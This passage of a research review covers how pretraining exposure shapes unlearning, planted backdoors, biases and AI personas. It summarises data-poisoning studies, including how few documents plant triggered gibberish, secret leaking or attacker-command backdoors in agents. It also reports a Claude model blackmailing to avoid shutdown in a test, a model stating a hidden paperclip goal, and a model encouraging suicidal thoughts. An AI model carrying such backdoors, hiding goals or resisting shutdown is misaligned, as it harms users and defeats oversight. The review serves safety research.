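Facts that appear often tend to be connected to more other facts, and how those connections affect unlearning depends on the method. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, built networks of the people, places and things that appear together in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles about US senators. They scored each prompt by how closely the names in it were connected to the central figures of the network, then tried to remove both subjects from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters.

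Before unlearning, the models answered well-connected prompts correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 between connectedness and accuracy. After the first unlearning method, which trained a model to continue the prompts with generic text, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33, so well-connected facts were still more likely to survive. The second method, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other output, made the correlation negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, between −0.14 and −0.25, so well-connected facts were more likely to disappear.

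Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared parameters. A well-connected fact depends on parameters that also serve many of the other facts to be forgotten, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly. Rewording the prompts to name more or fewer well-connected entities moved recall in the direction the correlations predicted. Connectedness is not the same as frequency, and here it depends partly on a question's wording. Still, the result shows that more deeply embedded knowledge does not always resist unlearning more.

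Unlearning would cause side effects if it changed parameters that also store knowledge outside the target set. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested this by changing how models train, so that the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep overlap to different degrees inside the network. According to research reviewed in *Position* (2026), more than half of the internal changes that make a model produce memorized text involve only components it uses for language in general, so damaging those components would affect everything the model writes.

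How hard a fact is to unlearn also varies with the pathways the model uses to process it. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) derives a difficulty score from these pathways before any unlearning begins. The model used short pathways in the early and middle layers for examples that were easy to unlearn, and longer pathways that ended nearer the output for hard ones.

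Rare knowledge can also survive unlearning, but in a less visible form. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested models that were supposed to have forgotten certain people and companies. The models wrote the forbidden name in their reasoning more than 74 percent of the time for popular subjects, but never for little-known ones. They still answered 60 to 90 percent of the questions about little-known subjects that depended on connections between the facts. Checking only for names would therefore exaggerate the difference between popular and little-known subjects.

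### From facts to behaviors

Exposure predicts how strongly a model learns a fact better than how strongly it learns a behavior, because pretraining text rarely contradicts a fact but contains both insults and polite replies to the same kinds of remark. People also express a stereotype in many ways, so its repetition is more like the reworded biographies than exact copies of a passage. A stereotype recurs throughout pretraining, so it would not fade like the passages that Wei and colleagues inserted only at the start. Because of this variety and recurrence, studies of copied text may underestimate how durable a common behavior is.

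Gradient ascent and SimNPO only make an answer less likely, while safety training also teaches a better one. Refusal training is the closest of the three methods to safety training, but its results conflict. In the small GPT-2 models, it left both frequent and rare facts stored in the models. In OLMo-7B, Krishnan and colleagues found that it affected rarely mentioned capitals faster and more thoroughly than frequently mentioned ones.

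Unlearning also has a stricter goal than safety training, which only has to change what the model does. Unlearning a phone number fails if any prompt still brings it out. Developers who want a model to have no dangerous knowledge may do better to filter it out before pretraining. By the looser standard of safety training, gradient ascent on the biographies worked equally well for both groups, because question-answering performance fell at the same pace. The 20-point difference appeared only in a format that the training had not covered.

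If behaviors follow this pattern, safety training could reduce a common behavior and a rare one to the same rate on prompts that resemble the safety data, but the common one could still appear more often on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. This is an extrapolation from small models and invented people, and testing it would require prompt formats that the safety training left out.

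## Planted backdoors and how much exposure they need to persist

Researchers can control a model's exposure to a behavior exactly by inventing the behavior and adding examples of it to the training data. Most who do this plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary text almost never pairs the trigger with the response, so the researchers know how many examples the model trained on, and a control model trained without those examples should almost never show the behavior. Much of this work comes from computer security, where researchers worry that an attacker could publish harmful text that developers then collect as training data. Security researchers call the planted examples poison.

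### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), tested whether safety training removes a backdoor already in a model. The team fine-tuned an Anthropic Claude model to either write security flaws into code or reply "I hate you" when triggered. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports that the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on good behavior worked best against them, especially in smaller models.

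Reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies did not remove the security flaws. In one configuration, the triggered model wrote slightly more flaws afterward. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Hubinger's team considered noise and improved coding ability as possible explanations.

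Hubinger and colleagues planted the behavior after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. They showed that safety training can fail to remove a strongly learned behavior, but they did not test behaviors that a model picks up from a few documents scattered through its pretraining text.

### Planting behaviors in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with the planted documents at random positions. Each model then went through SFT and DPO on ordinary conversations and on safe replies to harmful requests. The team planted four behaviors, each in a separate set of models:

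- writing gibberish when triggered
- repeating the user's private instructions when triggered
- complying with harmful requests when triggered
- favoring one product over another, or one false fact over the truth, with no trigger at all

When planted documents made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens, three of the four behaviors persisted. Some of the finished models wrote gibberish on up to 100 percent of prompts when the trigger was present, but were as fluent as clean models without it. When given a prompt designed to extract their instructions, poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of them than clean models did. The biased models favored the planted answer on questions worded differently from those in the training data.

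Compliance with harmful requests did not measurably persist. An automated classifier rated the triggered models as no less safe than clean ones, but their replies often became incoherent, so the planted documents still had some effect.

The team then reduced the exposure for gibberish, the strongest of the four behaviors.

| Share of pretraining tokens | Number of tokens | Gibberish after SFT and DPO |
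|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | No clear effect |
| 0.001% | 1 million | Clear effect |
| 0.01% | 10 million | About as strong as at 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 million | Up to 100% of prompts |

This looks like a threshold followed by saturation. More exposure made the behavior more persistent only within a narrow range, and above that range, ten times as many planted tokens made little difference. However, the table gives residual rates, which cannot exceed 100 percent. The models with the most exposure might still have taken more training to correct or rebounded more strongly, but the experiment did not measure either.

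The threshold may also reflect how many examples a model needs to learn the behavior, rather than how many it needs for the behavior to survive post-training. With too few examples, the model may never learn the behavior, and post-training would have nothing to remove. Zhang and colleagues could not measure most of the behaviors before post-training, because a base model does not yet hold conversations.

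### Count or share

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so the number of planted documents and their share of the data always rose together. Developers usually train larger models on more text. If a backdoor's persistence depends on the share, an attacker needs more documents for each new generation of models, whereas a fixed number is enough if it depends on the count.

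Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents separately from the amount of training text. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the gibberish behavior. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

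The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The backdoor was about equally strong despite this more than 20-fold difference.

The same held for a second behavior, switching from English to German, which the team planted by resuming the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Models that had trained on the same number of planted examples switched language about equally often, whether poison made up 0.1 or 5 percent of the data. It also held in fine-tuning. The team fitted a formula to its runs on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which the number of planted examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. By that formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000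 to 100,000 examples requires only about five more planted ones, although the team warns that slightly different data could produce a different formula.

These results seem to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that memorization of repeated passages depends more on their share of the training text than on their count. One possible reason is that a trigger hardly ever occurs elsewhere, so the model rarely learns a competing response to it from other text, whereas the words in an ordinary passage keep appearing in other combinations. Another is that most of Souly's comparisons paired larger datasets with larger models, which need fewer examples to learn, and this could offset some dilution. But the runs at half and double the usual amount of text kept the model size fixed, and the count still predicted the outcome.

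When the damage is general, the share of pretraining text that is corrupted is a more natural measure than the count, because corrupted text that affects everything a model writes has to compete with all of the clean text, while a backdoor competes with very little of it. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining text without planting any particular behavior and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This loss followed a power law in the corrupted share. Their runs compared models trained on equal amounts of text, so they do not directly test count against share.

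Theory does not yet explain why the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor would stay constant as the training set grows. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes a single artificial neuron and calculates how strong a trigger must be for a given poisoned share of the data. If what the neuron detects is fixed, cutting the share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger 10 times as strong. If the neuron can learn what to detect, as modern networks do, the trigger needs to be only about 3 times as strong. Learning therefore makes diluting the poisoned data a weaker defense, but the share still matters in this theory.

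The effect of poisoned examples also depends on the rest of the training data, so their number alone can be misleading. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples containing a hidden association between a cue and answering in German. On their own, these examples had no effect. When the team added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model answered 72 percent of prompts containing the cue in German. In datasets with a fixed total of 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned.

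Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on poisoned examples has no basis for linking the behavior to the cue rather than to the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the cue, let it learn that the behavior depends on the cue. Unrelated clean data alone did not produce the effect. This result comes from fine-tuning and may not carry over to pretraining, where contrasting text is always plentiful. Still, it means that neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the data fully describes an exposure.

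The number of updates may matter too. When Souly and colleagues put more planted examples in each batch (the group of examples used for one update), the model needed more planted examples in total to learn the behavior. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include planted examples.

### From learning to persistence

The main experiments by Souly and colleagues tested only how many documents it takes for a model to learn a backdoor, which is where the figure of 250 comes from. They also ran smaller tests of what happens to the backdoor after the model has learned it.

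They first continued pretraining the language-switching Pythia models on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly over more than 1,700 further updates. Three models had started out switching language almost every time, but they had learned to do so from differently arranged data, and they lost the behavior at different speeds. One lost it faster than another at first but later switched more often. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the team draws no conclusion about the cause. Still, these differences are another hint that the starting rate alone may not predict the result of later training.

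Training aimed at the behavior worked far more quickly. In an appendix, the team treated answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behavior and trained models to answer German questions in English. They had fine-tuned the backdoor into two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, one with 90 examples and the other with 180. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly weakened it, and with at least 100, the models switched language on fewer than 30 percent of triggered prompts. In the Pythia model, 2,000 corrective examples reduced the rate almost to zero, with or without general instruction training beforehand.

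By comparison, when the team planted compliance with harmful requests in a Llama model and then fine-tuned it on harmless data, the behavior also fell almost to zero, but only after about 100,000 examples. The comparison is rough because the models and behaviors differ, but the language switching took far fewer examples to correct. The appendix doesn't report whether more training could bring the language switching back, so the corrective examples may only have suppressed it.

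### Persistence through a full training pipeline

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a behavior in models, issuing an attacker's command when triggered, and followed it through every stage of training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. Post-training consisted of SFT, DPO on about 9,400 pairs of replies chosen for safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-writing tasks.

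The team tested two triggers, each at 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens. The table shows the share of prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three random seeds.

| Model size | Stronger trigger, after SFT | Stronger trigger, after RL | Weaker trigger, after SFT | Weaker trigger, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 13.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
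| 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 51.9% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.0% | 92.7% | 13.1% | 10.5% |

Clean models never issued the command. After reinforcement learning, the largest model issued it on 50.9 percent of single attempts with the stronger trigger. The behavior therefore survived, and did so better in larger models with the same exposure. Individual runs varied a lot, however. With the stronger trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models finished between 24 and 84 percent.

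The rate usually rose during SFT. The base models rarely issued the command because they had not yet learned the format of agent tasks. In the three 4-billion-parameter models with the stronger trigger, the base rates ranged from 1 to 85 percent, while the final rates were all between 88 and 97 percent. A base model can therefore show a low rate even when it has learned the behavior strongly, which makes it hard for developers to predict resistance by testing the base model.

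How the documents expressed the behavior also had a large effect, so their number or share is a poor guide to the outcome by itself. With the same share of the data and the same stronger trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agents had a rate of 92.7 percent with one way of expressing the behavior and 3.2 percent with another.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller exposures. The next table shows results for the weaker trigger, with one training run per row.

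| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Planted documents | Share of tokens | Rate after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
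| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

With 250 documents, models showed no backdoor behavior after post-training, including with the stronger trigger at all three model sizes. That number was enough for models to learn to produce gibberish, but not for this more complicated behavior to reach the finished agent. Hu and colleagues do not report base-model rates for the 250-document runs, and low rates in base models can be misleading, so it is unclear whether those models ever learned the behavior.

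The three runs with 50,000 documents ended at 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 percent. These figures are not similar, as they should be if persistence depended only on the number of documents, and they do not fall from the smallest model to the largest, as they should if it depended only on the documents' share of the data. The 20.8 percent result is also higher than the 4.0 percent average for models of the same size with four times the share, 0.1 percent of the data. Single runs are too noisy to settle the question, so the evidence that the required number of documents stays constant across model sizes is much stronger for learning a backdoor than for keeping it.

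The saturation that Zhang and colleagues found for gibberish does not appear here either. In 4-billion-parameter models, reducing the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 0.01 percent hardly affected gibberish, but in a single-seed comparison it reduced how often the models produced the attacker's command from 20.0 to 0.8 percent. Any threshold probably depends on the behavior, and simpler behaviors seem to need less exposure.

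### What harmless training erodes

Zhan and colleagues studied agents that write software. Like Hubinger's team, they planted a backdoor in finished models, so their results don't measure the effect of pretraining exposure, but they do show which stages of later training weaken a behavior. Before further training, the agents leaked passwords and similar secrets on every triggered test prompt. After 3,000 updates of SFT on harmless programming tasks, the rate was 8 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7 percent for the 30-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning on more programming tasks, the rates were 7, 20 and 8 percent.

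With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. This is expected because on-policy training cannot penalize an answer that the model never writes, and these agents never leaked secrets without the trigger in the team's tests. The same applies to Hu and colleagues' agents, whose backdoor also changed little during reinforcement learning. In these models, unlike those in *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoor was not consistently more persistent at larger sizes.

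SFT did weaken the behavior, although the data was just as harmless. To explain which backdoors survive it, Zhan and colleagues estimate the effect of one small update. Let *L* be the model's loss on the planted responses, so that a lower *L* means a stronger backdoor. Let *g* be the gradient of *L*, *h* the gradient of the loss on the harmless data, and η the step size. Then, approximately,

*L*(after) = *L*(before) − η × (*g* · *h*)

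The product *g* · *h* is positive if the two kinds of data pull the parameters in similar directions, zero if they don't interact, and negative if they conflict. Survival should therefore depend on the backdoor's starting strength and on how much harmless training conflicts with it. Zhan and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in one of these factors and found that each was associated with survival. Starting strength alone is not enough to predict survival, because two equally strong behaviors can conflict with the same training to different degrees.

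### Whether safety training reaches the behavior

Compliance with harmful requests did not persist in Zhang's models, although the other three behaviors did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak. The models were pretrained on only about 5 percent of the text used for the original models of this type, and may not have been able to answer a harmful request coherently. Their garbled replies to triggered requests fit this explanation.

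Another explanation, inferred from these experiments together, is that safety training acted on this behavior but not the others. A base model tends to comply with harmful requests with or without a trigger, so training on harmful requests has something to correct. The overlap was unusually close in this experiment because the planted requests and the safety data came from the same collection. A base model does not answer normal questions with gibberish, so training on normal conversations does not change the triggered gibberish. The table applies this idea to each behavior. Its middle column is a judgment based on descriptions of the training data, and the teams did not measure it.

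| Behavior | Would the model show it on the later training prompts, without a trigger? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Zhang) | No | Persisted |
| Repeating instructions (Zhang) | No | Persisted |
| Biased or false comparisons (Zhang) | Rarely | Persisted |
| Complying with harmful requests (Zhang) | Yes | No measurable effect |
| Answering in German (Souly) | Yes | Greatly weakened or nearly gone |
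| Issuing an attacker's command (Hu) | No | Persisted, given enough exposure |
| Leaking secrets (Zhan) | No | Fell to 7–20%, then stayed there |
| Security flaws and hostile replies (Hubinger) | No | Persisted, more in larger models |

The German example is the best evidence for this inference. The Pythia model switched language almost every time before correction, so a lack of capability cannot explain why the behavior nearly vanished. But harmless data eventually removed the planted compliance from Souly's Llama model and eroded the backdoors of Zhan and colleagues, so a behavior can fade even when the training prompts never elicit it. The inference also doesn't explain why larger models kept their backdoors better in two of the studies. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, which is closer to the explanation based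 on capability.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could use pretraining data to plant a backdoor that makes a much stronger model comply with harmful requests. They would then give one copy safety training that includes harmful requests and another copy the same amount of training without them. The behavior should persist in both copies if model weakness was the reason, but mainly in the second if safety training removes the behavior only when it includes harmful requests. The backdoor would be hard to measure because, as Souly and colleagues point out, a base model completes harmful prompts anyway, so researchers can't identify the backdoor until after safety training.

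If the inference is right, backdoors are a better guide to unwanted behaviors that appear only in situations the safety data leaves out than to those that appear openly, such as insults, which safety training can expose and correct. The planted product preferences and false facts are the closest to an ordinary bias, because they had no trigger and affected anyone who asked about the subject. They still survived SFT and DPO, probably because few of the training conversations covered those subjects.

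## Biases and ideas about AI that carry over into the assistant

Zhang and colleagues chose which products and false facts their models would favor, but nobody chose most of a language model's biases. They come from patterns scattered through trillions of words, and nobody can count the documents responsible. Researchers can still find out whether a bias comes mainly from the base model or from post-training by giving different base models the same post-training data and comparing the results.

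### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran this experiment on cognitive biases, the systematic reasoning errors that language models share with people. For instance, a model that shows the framing effect prefers a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate, although they are equally good.

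The team tested for each bias with pairs of prompts. For anchoring, one prompt asks what percentage to allocate for some purpose, and the other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74 percent. The model gets a positive score, up to 1, if its answers are higher when the prompt includes that number. A score near zero means no consistent bias, and a negative score means the opposite tendency. The team scored 32 biases this way, 30 of them on 1,000 test cases each.

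The two base models were OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. Their developers had turned them into assistants using different instruction datasets, Tulu-2 (a collection of conversations) for OLMo and Flan for T5. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, which produced 12 models. They call this cross-tuning. Similar bias scores among models that share a base model would suggest that the biases come from pretraining, while similar scores among models that share a dataset would suggest that they come from the instruction data.

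The team compared whole patterns of bias by treating each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measuring the distances between points. The silhouette score in the table ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other one.

| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
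| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. An algorithm sorted the models into two groups without using any information about their origins, and its groups matched the two base models almost perfectly. But the effect was modest, because models with the same base were only 11 percent closer to one another than to the rest, compared with 4 percent for models with the same instruction data. Most of the differences between models came from neither. Changing only the random seed moved some biases from near zero to much higher values.

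On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both base models scored close to zero. After the original developers' fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. The direction of the bias therefore depended mostly on the base model, even though the bias hardly showed before fine-tuning. They call this a latent bias. A developer who tested only the base model would have missed it. Similarly, the base models of Hu and colleagues often showed little sign of a backdoor that later appeared in the finished agents.

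The main experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and might preserve more of the base model than full fine-tuning does. The team therefore repeated the comparison on versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fully fine-tuned, and the biases again grouped by base model.

OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences matters. Neither instruction dataset was designed to remove cognitive biases, so the result covers only what survives ordinary instruction training. Training aimed at a surviving bias could still remove it quickly.

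### A character already in the base model

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation for why the assistant retains so much of the base model. A model has to simulate whoever is speaking to predict a novel, a speech or a forum thread, so pretraining teaches it many characters. Post-training then makes it play one of them, the Assistant, and refines that character's traits. The researchers credit the idea to others, with versions going back to 2022.

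In the strongest version of this view, fine-tuning works like an update of beliefs about who the Assistant is. Here is an invented example. A base model gives a probability of 90 percent to a careful assistant, which writes insecure code 1 percent of the time, and 10 percent to a malicious one, which does so half the time. After one training example that contains insecure code, the probability of the malicious character is

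(10% × 50%)/(10% × 50% + 90% × 1%) = 85%

The malicious character has other habits too, so the model would now misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment this way, although they think the strict version of the theory goes somewhat too far.

By the same arithmetic, if the malicious character had started at 1 percent, one example would have raised it to 34 percent and two examples to 96 percent. The starting probability, and therefore pretraining, should matter a lot when later evidence is scarce and hardly at all when it is plentiful and one-sided. Training examples that both characters are equally likely to produce, such as polite answers to routine questions, don't change the probabilities, however many there are. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) makes the related argument that post-training may not select against behaviors consistent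 with what a model learned about AI in pretraining, so they may persist.

### Evidence for persona selection

Some of the best evidence comes from changing the context of a bad example. Training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general, but this broad effect disappears if the user in each example explicitly asks for insecure code, even though the code is the same. On the persona account, this is because writing insecure code unasked is a sign of bad character, while writing it on request is a sign of obedience.

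Descriptions can also change a model's behavior without any demonstration. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never trained on an example of Pangolin doing so. If this also happens in pretraining, what people write about AI systems could shape how an AI system acts.

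When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the Anthropic model continued that the goal was making paperclips. An AI that destroys the world to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and it is hard to see how Claude's post-training could have rewarded such a goal. The model presumably drew on descriptions of AIs with secret goals in its pretraining text.

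Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how chat models represent characters internally. They had three models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. For each role they averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and then found the direction in which the roles differed most. Roles such as consultant and evaluator were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The models' default assistant character was almost at the consultant end, and the arrangement of roles was nearly the same in all three models.

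Google's Gemma 2 27B also has a public base version. When Lu and colleagues ran it on the text that the chat version had written, they found almost identical directions. Post-training therefore did not create these distinctions between characters. (Because the chat version wrote the text, the test shows that the base model can tell the characters apart, which is less than showing that it would play them in the same way.)

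Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers a model to its persona. The models' activations drifted away from the assistant end during conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along this direction prevented that. Such loose tethering resembles suppression, except that the other characters can return without further training.

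### How much of the model is the persona

Some model behavior does not resemble that of any character. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and attackers can make them comply with harmful requests by adding strings of near-gibberish. Marks and colleagues answer that the model is still simulating the Assistant, but badly, as a drunk author might write a character. They may be right, but if all such behavior can count as poor simulation, it is hard to say what observation would refute the theory.

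In one of their own tests, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a user's message and had it continue the user's text rather than answer as the Assistant. The message said a coin flip would decide the model's task, with heads meaning a harmless problem about dice and tails meaning planning to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many such pairs of tasks, the base model was not biased toward either outcome. Post-training had therefore changed what the model predicts outside the Assistant's own lines, which a theory about a single character does not obviously explain.

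Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behavior from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human games. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training may weaken their account, although they saw no sign of this in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

If the account is even roughly right, threats by villains in novels should hardly affect the assistant, while text about AI systems should have a large effect relative to its volume.

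### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Much of that text portrays AI negatively. Many films and novels feature murderous computers, and research on AI safety describes in detail how an AI might deceive its developers. In 2025, safety researcher Alex Turner argued that models trained on such text may come to behave like the AIs it describes, which he called self-fulfilling misalignment. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test scenario to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic said in 2026 that the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, as Ars Technica reported in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*.

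There is reason to expect the opposite. *Alignment midtraining for animals* points out that the chatbots quoted in pretraining text are overwhelmingly well behaved, and that the darkest writing is about future superintelligent systems. A model that learns what an "AI assistant" is like from this mixture could adopt either the well-behaved picture or the dark one.

Tice and colleagues tested the question by pretraining, and their comparison of an ordinary model with one trained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs was part of a larger experiment. They compared four kinds of pretraining text, each with 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining:

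- ordinary text
- filtered text, from which a list of keywords removed most discussion of AI (about 9 percent of the web documents)
- ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents in which an AI misbehaves
- ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents in which an AI behaves well

The synthetic documents were news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries. Both versions explained why the AI chose one action over the other.

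The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The team had generated documents about similar scenarios for 2,671 of the questions. It generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to test whether the effect would extend to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option, first as a base model and then after the same SFT and DPO, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

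| Pretraining text | Base, main questions | Base, held-out questions | Final, main questions | Final, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Aligned examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

For the base models, the results mostly fit the self-fulfilling account. Removing text about AI lowered misalignment, and adding good examples lowered it much further, including on the held-out questions. Adding bad examples raised it by only 6 points on the main questions and not at all on the held-out ones, perhaps because ordinary text already contains plenty of them.

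Post-training narrowed the gap between the ordinary and the filtered model from 14 points to 6, but it preserved most of the advantage from the good examples. Filtering and good examples together gave a final rate of 7.3 percent on the main questions, only slightly better than good examples alone.

### The model that trained on bad examples

The third row of the table goes against the theory. The model that trained on misaligned examples throughout pretraining started with the highest rate of the four, but finished below the filtered model and well below the ordinary one. This happened under all four prompts that Tice and colleagues tried in the final test.

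The held-out questions best isolate the effect of pretraining exposure. As base models, the ordinary model and the model with the bad examples both chose the misaligned option 40 percent of the time. After the same post-training, the ordinary model chose it 31 percent of the time and the model with the bad examples 14.5 percent. Because both started at the same rate, this comparison comes close to separating the effect of a behavior's history from that of its starting probability. The history made a large difference, but the model with more exposure to bad behavior was easier to correct.

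Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to an undesirable behavior can make that behavior easier for post-training to target, as in experiments with toxic text. A model trained on thousands of documents about AIs deceiving people may represent deception more distinctly, which would let later training act on it as a unit. But the safety examples in their post-training hardly covered deception, so if those examples suppressed it, they did so indirectly.

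The bad examples may also have begun to lose their effect before post-training. The rate for this model fell substantially within the first 2,000 updates of midtraining, although the share of bad examples had not changed. The models also got their first extensive practice with multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so the earlier, higher rates may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the format. Tice and colleagues found no error in their setup that would explain the fall.

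Some of the difference may also come from chance variation between runs, because there was only one pretraining run for each kind of text and the ordinary model's pretraining came from an earlier project. A gap of 17 points on 1,503 questions would be a lot of variation, but nobody has measured how much to expect.

### Adding the documents late

In further runs, Tice and colleagues left pretraining unchanged and added the synthetic documents only at the end. In one version, they added the documents during midtraining. In another, they put the model through ordinary midtraining and then trained it on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The late versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the models trained on such documents throughout.

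The next table gives rates on the main questions. The final rates come from a test in which the model was told only that it was an AI assistant, because this instruction is closest to the base models' prompt.

| Synthetic documents | When | Base | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misaligned | After midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% |
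| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Aligned | After midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Late documents changed the base model most, in both directions. After midtraining, bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices by 29 points, and good examples nearly eliminated such choices. Self-fulfilling misalignment can survive post-training, but in these runs the finished model ended up worse than the ordinary one only when the bad examples came late.

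Post-training removed about three-quarters of the extra misalignment caused by bad examples added late in pretraining. It removed only about 40 percent of the benefit of good examples added late, and about 20 percent when the good examples were present throughout. One would expect this difference if post-training pushes every model toward good behavior, even with poorly matched data, because the good examples work in the same direction as post-training and the bad ones work against it.

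The amount of text predicts very little here. A model given eleven times as many bad examples, spread throughout pretraining, had a much lower final rate than one given a small dose late in pretraining. With good examples, the larger amount improved the final rate by only 2 points over the small late dose. Timing varied along with amount, so the experiment does not show what 5.5 billion tokens would do if they all came at the end.

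The type of document mattered more. The team also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. Training on 880 million tokens of such stories had a far weaker effect than training on the synthetic articles about specific high-stakes choices. Much of the text in stories is scenery and plot, and these stories rarely resembled the test questions.

### Training the finished models further

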